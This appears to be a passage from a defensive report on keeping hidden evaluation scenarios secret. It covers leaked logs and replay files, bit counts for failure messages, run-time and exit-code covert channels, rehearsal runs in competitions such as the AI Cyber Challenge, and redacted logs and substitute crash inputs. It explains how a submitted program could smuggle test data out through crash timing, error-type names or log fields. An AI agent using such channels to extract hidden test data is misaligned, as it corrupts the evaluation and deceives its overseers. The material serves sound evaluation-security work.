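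The readings were valuable because a battery program does better if it knows how much electricity a house will use in the next few hours. Four of the top five teams accounted for future demand and solar generation. The team that finished second had used actual future values for the public houses in the first phase, then had to replace them with forecasts for the hidden houses. A team that extracted the hidden readings would not need to forecast them.

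The scoring rules limited the damage. In the final phase, the exposed houses made up 60% of the public score but only 30% of the score that decided the winners. Half of the deciding score came from the seven test houses, which the organisers had not yet loaded when they switched off the logs. If a team used leaked data to improve its result on the exposed houses by 0.05, its public score would improve by 0.03 and its final score by 0.015, which could still change a close ranking.

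Accidental exposure and deliberate extraction call for different precautions. After an accidental crash, someone can read the log and remove anything that describes the scenario. A team trying to extract the data can choose what its program writes, so it can disguise the most useful values as ordinary debugging output. It could even encode them in the timing of a crash or in a bare status message, though this would leak data much more slowly.

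Evaluators often can't tell from a single log whether a team printed inputs to extract the test data or to debug a crash. The team's intent matters when they decide whether to disqualify it, but doesn't affect whether the score is valid.

AIcrowd staff applied a similar restriction in another competition. In *Do you see submissions fail at the ranker after the last fix?*, they told felipe_b that they provided logs only for validation runs because other logs could leak data. They then suggested that the program probably relied on a fixed value missing from the test set. If so, they revealed the same fact about the test set as the error message would have.

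### One replay file in a small test

A leaked record does more damage when a test has few scenarios, even if it has thousands of questions. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) measures whether models keep their decisions up to date as new information arrives. Its 3,120 scored question-and-situation pairs all come from eight scenarios. If evaluators kept a test like this hidden, one leaked replay file would expose about 390 pairs, an eighth of the total. One leaked record from the rare-disease challenge would expose a single patient, less than a thousandth of the total.

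Physical tests can be even smaller. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a triage-robot evaluation with three scenarios: an open battlefield, a convoy ambush and an airplane crash. When each scenario tests a different attribute or setting, exposing one can also spoil all the evidence on that attribute or setting.

A team with a replay file can tune its system to the scenario without meaning to. Suppose the file covers ten probes with two options each. The team writes 20 versions of its agent, none of which is really better than a coin toss, and tries them all on the file. If their answers are independent, the best version will match the target on an average of 7.9 of the ten probes by luck. The team will naturally keep that version. If the sequestered test contains the same scenario and the agent answers it the same way, the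 expected score rises as follows:

| Scenarios in the test, with ten probes each | Without the replay file | After picking the best of 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 59.6% |
| 12 | 50% | 52.4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50.03% |

Real versions of an agent resemble one another, so picking among them would probably raise the score less. A team that studied the scenario and got all ten probes right would gain more, scoring 66.7% on the test with three scenarios and 54.2% on the test with 12. Neither gain requires anyone to write a rule for the scenario. The team may run the replay file after every change and think of it as a routine check that a repair hasn't broken anything.

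### Evidence that exposure raised scores

Real competitions provide much less evidence than this arithmetic might suggest. The clearest case is CityLearn, where a participant admitted using the exposed data. The fall in the leaderboard shows that the disqualified submissions had scored well, but the organisers didn't say in their announcement how those submissions would have scored without the data.

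The evidence that knowing the test cases raises scores is stronger for leaks that did not come from logs. In the Alzheimer's challenge, the best submissions agreed perfectly with the true disease grades, and an organiser acknowledged that donor overlap had made this possible. Karthik also calculated that memorising a donor's amyloid measurement from one brain region would give a concordance of 0.69 (where 1 is perfect agreement) with the same measurement in another region. SEA-AD's *Our Science* describes the best models' staging accuracy as near-perfect, but the models could have seen the same donors in training, which makes the result much less impressive.

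No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a leaked log or replay file raises scores on military triage scenarios. Evaluators who suspect a leak could estimate the effect by running the same submission on the exposed scenarios and on unexposed ones of similar difficulty. If it scores higher on the exposed scenarios, and by a much larger margin than submissions from teams that never received the log, the exposure has probably raised its score.

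## How much information short failure messages can carry

Evaluators could avoid most of this exposure by returning one word instead of a log. But even one word can reveal something about a hidden scenario, because the team's program reads the scenario and can behave differently depending on what it finds.

This can happen during honest debugging. Suppose the team with the pulse fault receives only the status "failed". Its programmers guess that a pulse value is missing, write a line to handle that case and submit again. If the status changes to "finished", they have learned that the hidden scenarios include a casualty with no pulse value. With the stack trace, they would have learned this one submission earlier.

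A team can also do this on purpose, with a program that fails only when its input has a certain property. In a 2020 contest on predicting how well neural networks generalise, jag729 (2020) asked in *Do Failed submissions count?* whether failed runs used up a team's allowance. They did, and pforet explained that a team could otherwise use errors to "probe" the private data.

*Kaggle hacking* (Towards Data Science, 2022), an article about the competition platform Kaggle, describes both debugging the format of a submission and testing a simple hypothesis against a protected dataset. In some Kaggle competitions, teams submit code, and Kaggle replaces the example data with the real test set when the code runs, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains. The team never sees the real data, but its code reads them, so whatever comes back can depend on them.

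### The ceiling on what a team can learn

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the evaluators return one of k messages after each run, counting "finished" as a message. After one submission the team has seen one of k messages, after two it has seen one of k × k sequences, and after n it has seen one of kⁿ. It can sort the possible hidden tests into at most that many groups, so on average it learns at most:

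log₂(kⁿ) = n·log₂(k) bits

Teams usually change their program after reading each message, but that doesn't raise the limit on how much information the messages can carry. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same count for analyses in which each step depends on earlier results, multiplying together the number of possible outputs at each step.

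With six possible messages, each submission can return up to log₂(6), or 2.585 bits. The teams in the industrial maintenance competition made 300 attempts in total, which would allow about 775 bits, or up to 97 characters of plain text. One team's limit of 50 attempts would allow 129 bits.

The limit is much higher if the evaluators return a status for each scenario. With 11 scenarios and six possible messages for each, there are 6¹¹ different reports, so the report on one submission can carry about 28 bits.

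A few bits can reveal a lot about a hidden test if the team already knows a lot about how it was built. Suppose the evaluators build each scenario from one of 1,000 templates, and the team has a copy of them all. Identifying a scenario's template takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Ten yes-or-no statuses can carry that much, as can four statuses with six possible messages each (6⁴ is 1,296). If each submission returns a separate status for every scenario, four submissions could identify the templates of all 11 scenarios. The team could then practise on something close to the hidden test without having seen any of it.

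Dwork and colleagues also calculate how much leaked bits can raise the chance of a misleading score. If that chance is at most β for any system chosen without feedback, it is at most 2ᵇ × β after b bits of feedback. By a standard inequality, a system chosen without feedback has at most a 2 in a billion chance of scoring at least 10 points above its true ability on a test of 1,000 independent cases. After 10 bits of feedback the limit rises to 2 in a million, and after 28.4 bits it is 75%, which offers little assurance. For a test with 100 cases, the limit starts at 14% and passes 100% after three bits, so it no longer guarantees anything. These are worst cases, and the real risk is usually far smaller, but a small test can give little feedback before the guarantee is lost.

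### Scenarios and answer keys

A failure report can expose only what the container can read, which means the scenario and any instructions that come with it. It can't expose the answer key if the key stays outside the container. Scores can, because the evaluators compute them by comparing the team's answers with the key. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) shows that a contestant can work out true labels from reported scores, and recommends ranking contestants only on cases for which they have never received a score. (Scores can carry information about scenarios too, since a program can vary its answers according to what it reads.)

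Competition organisers don't always distinguish between information about the answer key and information about the scenarios. On AIcrowd, robert_allaway argued in *Why do invalid submissions count against quota?* that an invalid submission shouldn't count against the quota because it returns no score. The organisers agreed and exempted up to five failures. The argument is right about the answer key, but a failure can still reveal information about the scenarios if a team's program reads hidden data before it fails.

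Error messages work better when teams submit files of answers. The *NeurIPS Competition Instructions and Guide* (2022), for a contest on educational data, allowed 15 submissions a day and didn't count those that failed because of errors. Teams ran their own programs and uploaded the predictions, so an error message about a badly formatted file would mostly describe something the team had written itself.

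### The confinement problem

The underlying security problem is much older than these competitions. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without letting the program pass the data to the program's owner. In a sequestered evaluation, the evaluators are the customer, the container is the program, and the team is the owner.

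Lampson's examples of leaks include shared files, messages to other programs and changes in the speed of the machine. The bill for using a program is the example most like a failure report, because the program's owner needs a copy and the program can affect its contents. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted bill would leak only a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating the leak would take more far-reaching measures.

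One such measure is masking, in which the customer decides what goes into each channel. Masking a failure report would mean sending the same message whatever happened, which is almost the same as returning no output. For hidden channels such as the machine's speed, Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit how much the channel can carry. The n·log₂(k) formula sets a limit of this kind.

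According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that a system could close the file and billing channels with little effect on performance, but that closing the hidden channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably.

### Elapsed time

A program can also send information through its run time, by waiting before it finishes. If the evaluators report times to the second and the limit is an hour, there are 3,600 possible values, which can carry up to 11.8 bits. One submission could then be enough to identify one template out of 1,000. If they report only which ten-minute band the run fell in, there are six possible values and the maximum is about 2.6 bits.

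In practice, run times are noisy. In *Product Matching*, a thread about an AIcrowd competition, a participant found that resubmitting a failed program sometimes worked. Staff explained that the failed runs had barely exceeded a ten-minute limit and that processor speeds varied slightly between machines. If noise makes times within the same minute indistinguishable, a run time of up to an hour can convey only 60 distinct values, or 5.9 bits. But Lampson pointed out that a program can encode its message so that it still gets through reliably, only more slowly.

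*Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) studies this channel in systems that let outsiders query a private database. These systems add random noise to each answer so that it reveals almost nothing about any one person, but the noise doesn't hide how long the answer took. In one example, a query always returns zero, but takes an hour if a particular man has watched adult films and less than a second if he hasn't.

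A refusal can also leak information. One of the systems, Airavat, rejected a whole query if any part of it broke a rule while running. An outsider could write a query that broke the rule only when it found a certain record, so the refusal would reveal that the record was there, just as a bare "failed" would.

Each small piece of a query handles one record, and their defence gives it a fixed running time. If the piece finishes early, the system waits until the time is up. If it runs over, the system stops it, substitutes a default answer chosen in advance and carries on with the rest of the query. Honest users can avoid the defaults by testing their queries on their own data and setting the time limit about 10% above the longest time they see.

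Haeberlen and colleagues tried five hostile queries. Without the defence, four of them took over a second longer when the target's record was present. With it, the difference was under a microsecond for all five. The defence also made three ordinary queries take 2.5 to 6.8 times as long.

Evaluators could copy this by giving every scenario a fixed slot, entering a default when the agent doesn't answer, and reporting only that the run is over. The scores would then need care, because they usually have no noise to hide the defaults. For example, NIST's list of the cases that received a default in its trojan-detector test can still carry one bit per case. Triage agents also lack a neutral default, and an honest team might never learn that its program had crashed.

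Evaluations rarely need this much protection. Haeberlen and colleagues needed it because a single leaked bit can reveal a secret about someone's life. Leaking a few bits about an invented casualty does much less harm, though scenarios built from real patients' records may need the stricter standard.

### Why honest teams learn less

A team reaches the ceiling only if all messages are equally likely and each one distinguishes between possible scenarios. Honest submissions are far from meeting these conditions. In the industrial maintenance competition, an attempt had four possible outcomes, but most attempts finished, so an outcome carried an average of 0.96 bits instead of the 2 bits it would carry if all four were equally likely. Most of that information was probably about the teams' own packaging, because the failures came from submissions that broke the required format.

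Honest teams also get repeated messages. If a team runs a program three times in a row with the same bug, it gets the same message each time, and the second and third add almost no information.

Some evidence comes from scores, which carry far more information than a status word. Kaggle shows teams a public score during a competition and ranks them at the end on a private score computed from different data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) found that the two differed by only 5–10% on average, so ordinary teams don't seem to fit their programs very closely to the public data.

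The exceptions are less worrying than they look, because the gaps between public and private scores were partly due to changes in the world. In a stock-market competition, the private scores came from later, real-world prices. In a sales-forecasting competition, many top teams assumed a trend would continue, and it didn't. These results don't rule out overfitting by a determined team, however, and the average is weak evidence about the few teams at the top of a ranking.

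### Lowering the ceiling

The formula suggests four defences: reporting one status per run, giving times in bands, using fewer messages and capping submissions. The table adds them one at a time for a team that starts with 50 submissions, 11 scenarios, six messages and a one-hour limit.

| What the evaluators return | Bits per submission | Bits in total | What an honest team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
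| A status for each scenario, and the time to the second | 40.2 | 2,012 | Nothing yet |
| One status for the run, and the time to the second | 14.4 | 720 | Which scenario failed, and how many did |
| One status, and the time in ten-minute bands | 5.2 | 258 | How close the run came to the limit |
| "Finished" or "failed", and the time band | 3.6 | 179 | Whether the program crashed, ran out of time or sent a malformed answer |
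| The same, with a cap of ten submissions | 3.6 | 36 | Forty chances to try a repair |

Reporting only a single status per run withholds the most information, but it can leave a team unable to tell what went wrong. On the medical imaging platform Grand Challenge, agaldran (2023) asked for a clue in *Submission Error* after being told only that the algorithm had "failed on one or more cases". The container had passed the team's own tests, and two similar submissions had succeeded. The reply was that the platform hides logs to protect the validation data.

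Banded times and fewer messages cause the most trouble for programs near a limit. The participant in *Product Matching* had changed only the model's weights, which were the same size as before, and couldn't understand why one version ran and four failed. The word "time-out" would have explained the failures. Including it is usually worth the fraction of a bit it reveals, because without it a team may spend days looking for a crash that never happened.

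Evaluators can give more detail about failures that happen before the container has access to the hidden data. A missing package at start-up can't depend on a scenario that the program hasn't read, so a full report of it reveals no information about that data.

A submission cap limits what a team can learn from failure messages only if failed runs count toward it, and platforms differ on whether they do. SIGNATE's *If an error occurs during the evaluation of my submission* confirms that they count. In *About submission limit*, DrivenData told cteceliker that teams had three submissions every seven days but that failed and cancelled runs did not count, so the cap did not limit n for a team probing with errors.

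Counting failed runs against the submission limit hurts honest teams. In *MDX*, alina_porechina asked why failed runs used up the daily limit in a music competition, and the discussion turned to how much easier debugging would be if they didn't. In *Submission time limit*, AIcrowd staff described a compromise to HaoheLiu. Teams in that competition could make five successful submissions and ten failed ones a day, and any further failures came out of the successful quota. This gives beginners room for mistakes and still caps the daily total at 15.

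A cap for each team may not be enough if teams share what they learn. The database systems that Haeberlen and colleagues describe count every query against a single budget for the database, whoever sent it, and stop answering when that budget runs out. Evaluators who suspect collusion could likewise add up the bits revealed to all teams and retire the scenarios when the total gets too high.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) sets out the rules for the final phase of the 2020 contest on generalisation. Each team's program first ran on data from the earlier phase, and the team could repair and resubmit it if it failed. A program that finished in time then ran once on the final data, with no time limit.

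## Finding faults in rehearsal runs before the sequestered run

Every limit on failure messages makes debugging harder for honest teams, so it helps to find most faults earlier, in rehearsal runs on scenarios that don't need to stay secret. The evaluators can return everything from these runs, including the stack trace and the inputs, because none of it describes a hidden scenario. If one rehearsal casualty had lacked a pulse value, the team in the earlier example could have read the whole crash log and fixed the bug without learning whether the hidden scenarios included such a casualty.

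Rehearsal scenarios also take less work to write than sequestered ones. A rehearsal meant only to find crashes doesn't need trusted humans to answer the probes first, because the harness can return a placeholder score.

### From a published interface to a frozen submission

Evaluators should start by publishing the interface specification, which lists every field, format and limit. NIST publishes the options its server uses to start each trojan detector, and a working example. For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) directed teams to public message definitions and to a tool that generated practice challenges.

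Evaluators can then check each submission when it arrives. NIST uses a program to check a container's settings before running the container, and teams can use the same program beforehand. Because these checks don't involve hidden data, evaluators can return full error messages and don't need to count a rejected submission against a team's limit, as the industrial maintenance competition did.

Teams also need the same software environment and limits as the sequestered run. NIST's evaluation machine has no network connection, so a detector that downloads a file at start-up would fail on it despite working on its developer's computer. DARPA promised teams at least 30 days' notice of each round's budgets, approximate time limits and maximum number of simultaneous challenges.

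The team can now run its program on a short rehearsal set, read the full logs, fix any faults and repeat. When the program works, the team freezes it so that the same version is run on the hidden scenarios. Evaluators can confirm this with a digest, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does.

DARPA enforced the freeze strictly. Each running system had to match a tagged release in its team's code repository, and the team lost access when the round opened. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that repair software, notes that any failure after that could stop a system permanently. NIST is more lenient and lets a team replace a container that is waiting in the queue. If the file changes, NIST's log records which version ran.

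### Passing a smoke test and failing the full run

A smoke test is a short run that checks whether a program works at all. NIST has a separate smoke test server for its trojan detectors, and it suppresses a container's own output only on the server that holds the sequestered models.

AIcrowd's *How to view logs for your submission?* describes a similar feature called debug mode. A team turns it on with one line in its submission's settings. AIcrowd then runs the code on a very small dataset in the same environment as the real run, shows the team the logs if the run fails, and records the lowest possible score. Before debug mode, staff read the logs of failed runs and passed on the relevant errors, which could take hours.

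AIcrowd considers the debug data worthless to participants, but in some competitions it is part of the test set. Using test cases for debugging is safe only if the evaluators treat those cases as public and leave them out of the final score.

On Grand Challenge, organisers can open a whole phase of a competition so that participants automatically see their logs, inputs and outputs. Grand Challenge's *Tips for running a challenge* warns organisers to do this only with public or synthetic data and never with a hidden test set, because the setting exposes the phase's entire dataset. The platform also emails the organisers when the setting is on, which is a sensible precaution because one wrong setting could spoil a test that took months to build.

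A program can pass any of these tests and still fail later. In *Pass smoke test but fail normal submission*, on the competition platform DrivenData, hl2659 reported that the log of the full run stopped at the line that started the program. Two other participants had the same problem. Staff offered to send the first two participants their errors privately, and suggested publicly that the smoke test was too small to include the unusual cases in the full test set. They advised teams to test on more of the training data.

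This explanation is plausible, though staff didn't publicly confirm it for any of the three. Suppose 1% of the hidden cases have a feature that crashes a program, such as an empty text. A smoke test of 20 randomly chosen cases has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including none of them. The program would probably pass, then almost certainly crash on a full set of 1,000 cases. A random smoke test would need 299 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

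There is little evidence on how many failures rehearsals prevent. The organisers of the industrial maintenance competition gave teams two practice scenarios to run on their own computers, with logs in the same format as the real ones. Patel and colleagues credit these scenarios for the low share of cancelled attempts, 3.0%, but they have no comparison group. The scenarios were meant to let teams find packaging and format errors before they submitted, but 17.7% of attempts still failed for those reasons. The practice run was optional, so some teams that failed may have skipped it.

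### What to put in a rehearsal set

Since a small random sample will miss rare cases, evaluators should choose rehearsal scenarios for the faults they might expose.

| What to include | A fault it can expose | How to choose it without copying |
|---|---|---|
| Every field, filled in | A misspelled field name, or text where the program expects a number | Generate values within the published ranges |
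| Missing values | A crash on a missing pulse | Remove every optional field at some point, whether or not a hidden scenario lacks it |
| The longest inputs and names | A filename too long for the program | Use the published maximum, not the longest hidden example |
| The slowest scenario | A time-out or a full disk | Make a synthetic scenario that needs somewhat more time, memory and disk space than any hidden one |
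| The full workload | Two processes that overwrite each other's files | Repeat synthetic scenarios until the number and timing match the real run |

Rehearsing missing values takes planning because several can be missing at once. A casualty record with 12 optional fields has 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations of present and missing values. A smaller set of 80 records could include one complete record, 12 that each lack one field, 66 that each lack two and one that lacks all 12. This set would trigger any crash caused by one or two missing values, but might not trigger one that requires exactly three.

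Such a thorough set makes a robustness test less of a surprise. Every team will have found some way to handle a missing pulse reading, so the evaluators can no longer learn whose agent would have crashed on one. They can still learn how each agent treats a casualty whose pulse is unknown, which matters more in a test of alignment.

Rehearsal scenarios are safer when their writer has seen the published specification but not the hidden scenarios. Changing the names and numbers in hidden scenarios is convenient because they are already in the right format, but a team could then practise on the hidden decisions. Once the rehearsal scenarios are written, someone who knows both sets should compare them.

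Software can help with the comparison, but it isn't reliable enough to use alone. Patel and colleagues describe 11 pairs of scenarios, each with one scenario for the development phase and one for the final evaluation. The organisers hid both sets and made the scenarios in each pair similar to test whether agents could handle a reworded task. A language model rated the similarity of the two texts in each pair at 0.83 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical.

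The closest pair of scenarios scored 0.984. One asks for a summary of all events for a piece of equipment in June 2020, and the other asks for the same summary for the first week of that month. If the first had been in a public rehearsal set, it would have revealed most of the second.

The least similar pair scored only 0.555, yet both scenarios are about whether the system supports a particular forecasting model. Only the model's name and the phrasing differ, so a team that solved one would probably have solved the other. A low score therefore doesn't show that a rehearsal scenario is safe to use, though a high score is still a good reason to rewrite it.

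Development scores didn't predict final scores well, even with close pairs like these. In the part of the competition that tested how agents carried out a plan, the correlation between the two was −0.13. With only 13 teams, that estimate is too uncertain to show that the true correlation is zero, but it gives evaluators no reason to treat a good rehearsal score as a prediction. A rehearsal is much more useful for checking whether a system runs.

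### The AI Cyber Challenge's three unscored rounds

DARPA held much larger rehearsals before the scored round of the AI Cyber Challenge. All seven finalists had to join three unscored rounds, which DARPA designed to test the interfaces and give the teams feedback. Zhang and colleagues explain that these rounds used a separate set of challenges under conditions that mirrored those of the scored round.

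The rounds grew quickly. The figures below for the unscored rounds come from Team Atlanta's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025). The budgets cover cloud computing and language models.

| Round | Opened in 2025 | Challenges | Budget per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unscored | 1 April | 2 | $30,000 |
| Second unscored | 6 May | 15 | $30,000 |
| Third unscored | 5 June | 30 | $80,000 |
| Scored | 26 June | 53 | $135,000 |

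The three rehearsals used 47 challenges, almost as many as the scored round, and their combined budget of $140,000 per team was slightly larger than the scored round's. Few evaluators could afford that, especially if experts have to write each scenario.

DARPA could give teams extensive records of the rehearsal rounds because it didn't need to keep the challenges secret from them afterwards. After each round, it gave every team the messages its system had exchanged with the competition's server and the activity data the system had sent out as it ran. Within seven days of each round's end, the team also regained access to its cloud machines and could collect whatever else it needed. DARPA delayed this access to encourage teams to build good logging into their systems. Teams could not share the data with one another or publish it until DARPA had announced the final results.

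The security company Trail of Bits had the clearest benefit. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), its system performed best in the first round, finding and repairing a flaw in both challenges for about $1,000. In the second round, the system stopped after 3 of 18 challenges because the component that searched for flaws couldn't handle the length of a filename. (Trail of Bits and Team Atlanta count the challenges in this round differently.)

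The team later reproduced the whole round, and its system succeeded on every challenge. The team knew the challenges by then, so this is better evidence that it had fixed the fault than that its system was good at finding flaws. In the third round, the system found or repaired flaws in 20 of 26 new challenges, and it finished second in the scored round. If it had stopped after three challenges again in the scored round, the team could have lost its $3 million prize. The fault had not appeared in the first round, perhaps because that round had only two challenges.

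Other teams found faults that appeared only at scale. In *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues describe one from the second round. Several parts of their system worked in parallel and saved files under the same name in the same folder. Files from failed attempts overwrote those from successful ones, and the system then submitted the wrong files.

*Two-year Recap* (2025), by a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, lists several more. In the first round, a collection of test inputs grew so large that compressing and decompressing it halted part of the system. Another component couldn't compile code written in a newer version of C. In the second round, the system reached the limits on language-model requests, and the software that passed messages between its components crashed under the load. A smoke test with a few small inputs would probably have missed everything except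 the C problem, which it would have caught only if one of the inputs used the newer version.

42-b3yond-6ug also built its own rehearsal set from publicly reported flaws. It collected more than 200 flaws from over 80 software projects, but only about 80 flaws in 40 projects were usable, partly because some projects wouldn't build with the competition's tools. The team restarted most tests whenever someone added a feature, so the system rarely ran for long without interruption. Short tests can't expose faults that develop slowly, and the scored round lasted about six days.

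Rehearsals also depend on copying details that seem trivial, such as names. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, had written a line of code to stop its system from "repairing" the test programs that feed inputs to a project. The line skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, because every test program the team had seen had a path like that. The team then found that the organisers had added "ossfuzz" to the names of projects. The system would have treated every file in such a project as a test program and repaired nothing.

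Team Atlanta found the bug in its own final integration test, hours after submitting what it thought was its last version and only hours before the deadline. Repairs, and the bonuses for linking them to the right flaws, later earned the team 307 of its 393 points. The bug would probably have done no damage, because no project in the scored round had such a name, but the team couldn't have known that in advance. Evaluators can prevent this kind of scare by using the same naming scheme in rehearsals as in the sequestered run.

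The three rehearsal rounds evidently did not prepare every team for a project as large as Wireshark, which probably filled two teams' disks in the scored round. All seven teams took part, so nobody can say how many more failures there would have been without the rehearsals.

Late changes by the organisers also reduced the value of the rehearsals. According to *Two-year Recap*, changes to the rules, the interfaces or the standard software images usually broke something in 42-b3yond-6ug's system, and each took a day or two to fix. DARPA issued its revised scoring rules on 6 June, the day after the third round opened and less than three weeks before the scored round. 42-b3yond-6ug wrote two new components to choose and submit its repairs in response to the final rulings on duplicate repairs and accuracy. It finished them too close to the deadline to test them much.

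The new components are an obvious place to look for the submission bug that lost the team most of its points for repairs, though the bug may have been elsewhere. Evaluators who expect teams to freeze their submissions should therefore freeze their own rules, interface and harness before the last rehearsal. If they have to change something afterwards, they should hold another short rehearsal, even with only a few scenarios.

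## Returning redacted logs and failure summaries

Some faults appear only in the sequestered run, despite every rehearsal. The evaluators have the complete log and can give the team an edited version. The table applies four methods, from least to most informative, to the invented log from earlier, in which a triage agent crashes on the case of an unresponsive eight-year-old with no pulse value.

| Method | What the team receives | What the team learns about the scenario |
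|---|---|---|
| Fixed error codes | `E3: exception in submitted code` | Something in it crashes the program |
| Reduced stack trace | `TypeError, triage.py, line 88` | A pulse value is missing or isn't a number |
| Allowed fields only | `stage=choose_action; field=heart_rate; status=missing; error=TypeError; line=88` | A casualty has no pulse value when the agent chooses an action |
| Length limit | The first or last 150 characters of the log | Anything that fits |

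For error codes, the evaluators write a short list before the run, with entries such as "missing package", "malformed answer", "out of time" and "exception in submitted code". The harness then picks the entry that fits what happened. It should not pass on the program's own exit status. A program can usually set this to any of 256 values, so it could send eight bits of scenario data with each run, compared with at most 2.6 bits for a list of six codes. The pulse team would learn that the fault was in its own code and not in the packaging, but it wouldn't learn where in the code. Faults that nobody foresaw are reported as "other", which gives the team little more information than "failed".

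To reduce a stack trace, the harness removes the error message, any printed values and every call outside the team's own files. It returns the error type and a line number. This is nearly as useful to the pulse team as the full trace, because the team can look up line 88 and see that the code there compares the pulse with 40.

A team that wants to extract data can still abuse a reduced trace. A program can create error types as it runs and put data in their names, as in `Age8Unresponsive`, so the harness should replace any type outside a standard list with "other". The harness should also return only the last line the program reached in the team's code. If it returned the whole chain of calls, a program could nest 20 calls, each to one of two functions, and send 20 bits. A single line number can still carry about 10 bits if the program has 1,000 lines that can fail.

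A stack trace doesn't help when an agent finishes normally but decides badly. A log restricted to approved fields can help a little, because it also covers runs that don't crash. The evaluators publish a form that lists the permitted fields and their permitted values. The team's program fills in the form as it runs, and the harness discards any line that doesn't fit. A free-text "comments" field would defeat the purpose, because the program could write anything in it. The team might learn from the log that the agent reached the decision stage and then returned no action. The evaluators also need to limit the number of lines, since 100 lines with four possible values each can carry 200 bits.

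A length limit is the loosest method. On DrivenData, rasyidstat asked to download a submission's predictions and preprocessed inputs to compare the platform's run with a local one. Staff replied that teams couldn't download either, and suggested writing the information they needed to the log, which has a maximum length. They added that they restricted logging less than usual because the competition's test data was less sensitive.

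That condition matters because a length limit restricts how much data a team can take, but not which data. The first 150 characters of the invented log include the child's age and condition and the two options. The last 150 contain the line number and the error message, so evaluators who set a limit should keep the end of the log. Keeping the end helps only against accidental leaks, since a team that wants the data can print it last. At eight bits a character, a log of 1,000 characters can carry 8,000 bits. A 1,000-character limit might protect most of a dataset with a million rows, but it would hardly protect a test with 12 scenarios.

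### Listing what may pass

Evaluators could instead start from the full log and delete whatever looks sensitive. This fails when a program writes a fact in a form they didn't expect. A filter that removes `age=8` will let through "paediatric case", and a team could have its program print the age backwards or as a number of blank lines.

An allowed list is also safer than a deletion list when the evaluators forget a field. If they leave a useful field off the allowed list, the team loses a detail but can ask for it next time, whereas leaving a sensitive field off the deletion list permanently exposes a scenario.

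Software companies have the same problem with crash reports from customers. A system called Scrash has programmers mark the variables that hold private data, then removes them from the report. Matos, Garcia and Romano object in *REAP* (2014) that this relies on programmers to mark everything sensitive, and that a report with data missing may no longer be enough to reproduce the error. The first objection is even stronger in a sequestered evaluation, because the programmers belong to the team that must not see the data.

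Deletion works better when the evaluators know what the secrets look like. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks for AI agents, describes a public release that omits local file paths, provider settings and authentication traces. The tasks are synthetic, so the sensitive material is mostly credentials and machine details, which have recognisable formats, unlike a description of a casualty.

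### Sending a substitute input

A programmer can usually fix a fault much faster with an input that reproduces it. In *Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy* (2008), Castro, Costa and Martin found a way to provide one without sending the original. They wanted to improve on existing crash reports, which copied parts of the computer's memory. In their example, a customer's web request overflows a space reserved for 20 characters on a server. The standard Windows XP crash report included the customer's name, credit card number and embarrassing purchase.

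Their method has four steps:

1. Record the program's input. When the program fails, replay the run and track how each byte of the input affects it.
2. At every branch that depends on the input, write down the condition that sent the program one way and not the other.
3. Give all the conditions to a solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and have it produce a new input.
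4. Send the new input to the developer. It takes the program down the same path to the same failure.

For the web server, the conditions required the first four characters to be "GET" and a space, and the next 21 to include no spaces or line breaks. The solver filled those 21 positions with zeros, and the resulting request still crashed the server.

Castro and colleagues also measure what the new input reveals. If a fraction α of all inputs of the same size satisfies the conditions, the report reveals −log₂(α) bits. The four fixed characters reveal eight bits each, and each of the others rules out only two of 256 possible values:

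4 × 8 − 21 × log₂(254/256) = 32.2 bits

Nearly all of this is the word "GET", which begins most web requests anyway.

The same calculation works for the casualty. Suppose the triage code checks that the patient is under 12 and unresponsive before it reads the pulse. The substitute must then be an unresponsive child under 12 with no pulse value, but the exact age and the blood oxygen can be anything. If ages from 0 to 99 are equally likely, as are the four levels of responsiveness, and half of all casualties lack a pulse value, the substitute reveals:

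log₂(100/12) + log₂(4) + log₂(2) = 6.1 bits

If only one casualty in 100 lacks a pulse value, the last term rises from 1 bit to 6.6 bits and the total rises to 11.7 bits. Castro and colleagues treat every possible input as equally likely, and they acknowledge that this ignores anything the developer already knows. Their measure can therefore understate how much a report reveals about the unusual cases that often crash programs.

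They tested a prototype on crashes in five real programs:

| Program | Share of the input's bits revealed, at most |
|---|---|
| Nullhttpd, a web server | 12.2% |
| Ghttpd, a web server | 5% |
| Microsoft SQL Server | Under 2% |
| Libpng, an image library | Under 2% |
| Microsoft Word | 0.19% |

The Word file was a confidential product specification. Microsoft's text-recovery tool found 28,295 words in the original but only two formatting labels and an "@" sign in the substitute. That report took 90 seconds to produce, and each of the others took 10 seconds or less.

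These results are impressive, but a small percentage of a large file can still be a lot of information. The Word document was 2.48 megabytes, so 0.19% is about 38,000 bits. Most of those bits probably describe the Word format rather than the text, but evaluators should still look at the number of bits rather than the percentage. The results may also differ for ordinary bugs, since four of the five crashes came from known security flaws, which were used because published attacks are a convenient source of inputs that crash programs.

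A substitute can reveal more than the fault requires because it has to follow the original path. If adults without a pulse value also crash the agent, the developer doesn't need to know that this casualty was a child. Matos and colleagues address this with software that searches for a different path to the same failure. In tests on six applications, their substitutes revealed an average of 16.78% of the input's bits. For the triage agent, this search might produce a record of an alert adult with no pulse value.

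The method is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. The model converts every word of its prompt into numbers and passes them through billions of floating-point calculations. Castro and colleagues' prototype couldn't translate floating-point instructions for the solver, so it kept the original value of any input byte those instructions used. With a language model, it would keep the entire prompt, so the substitute input would be identical to the hidden scenario.

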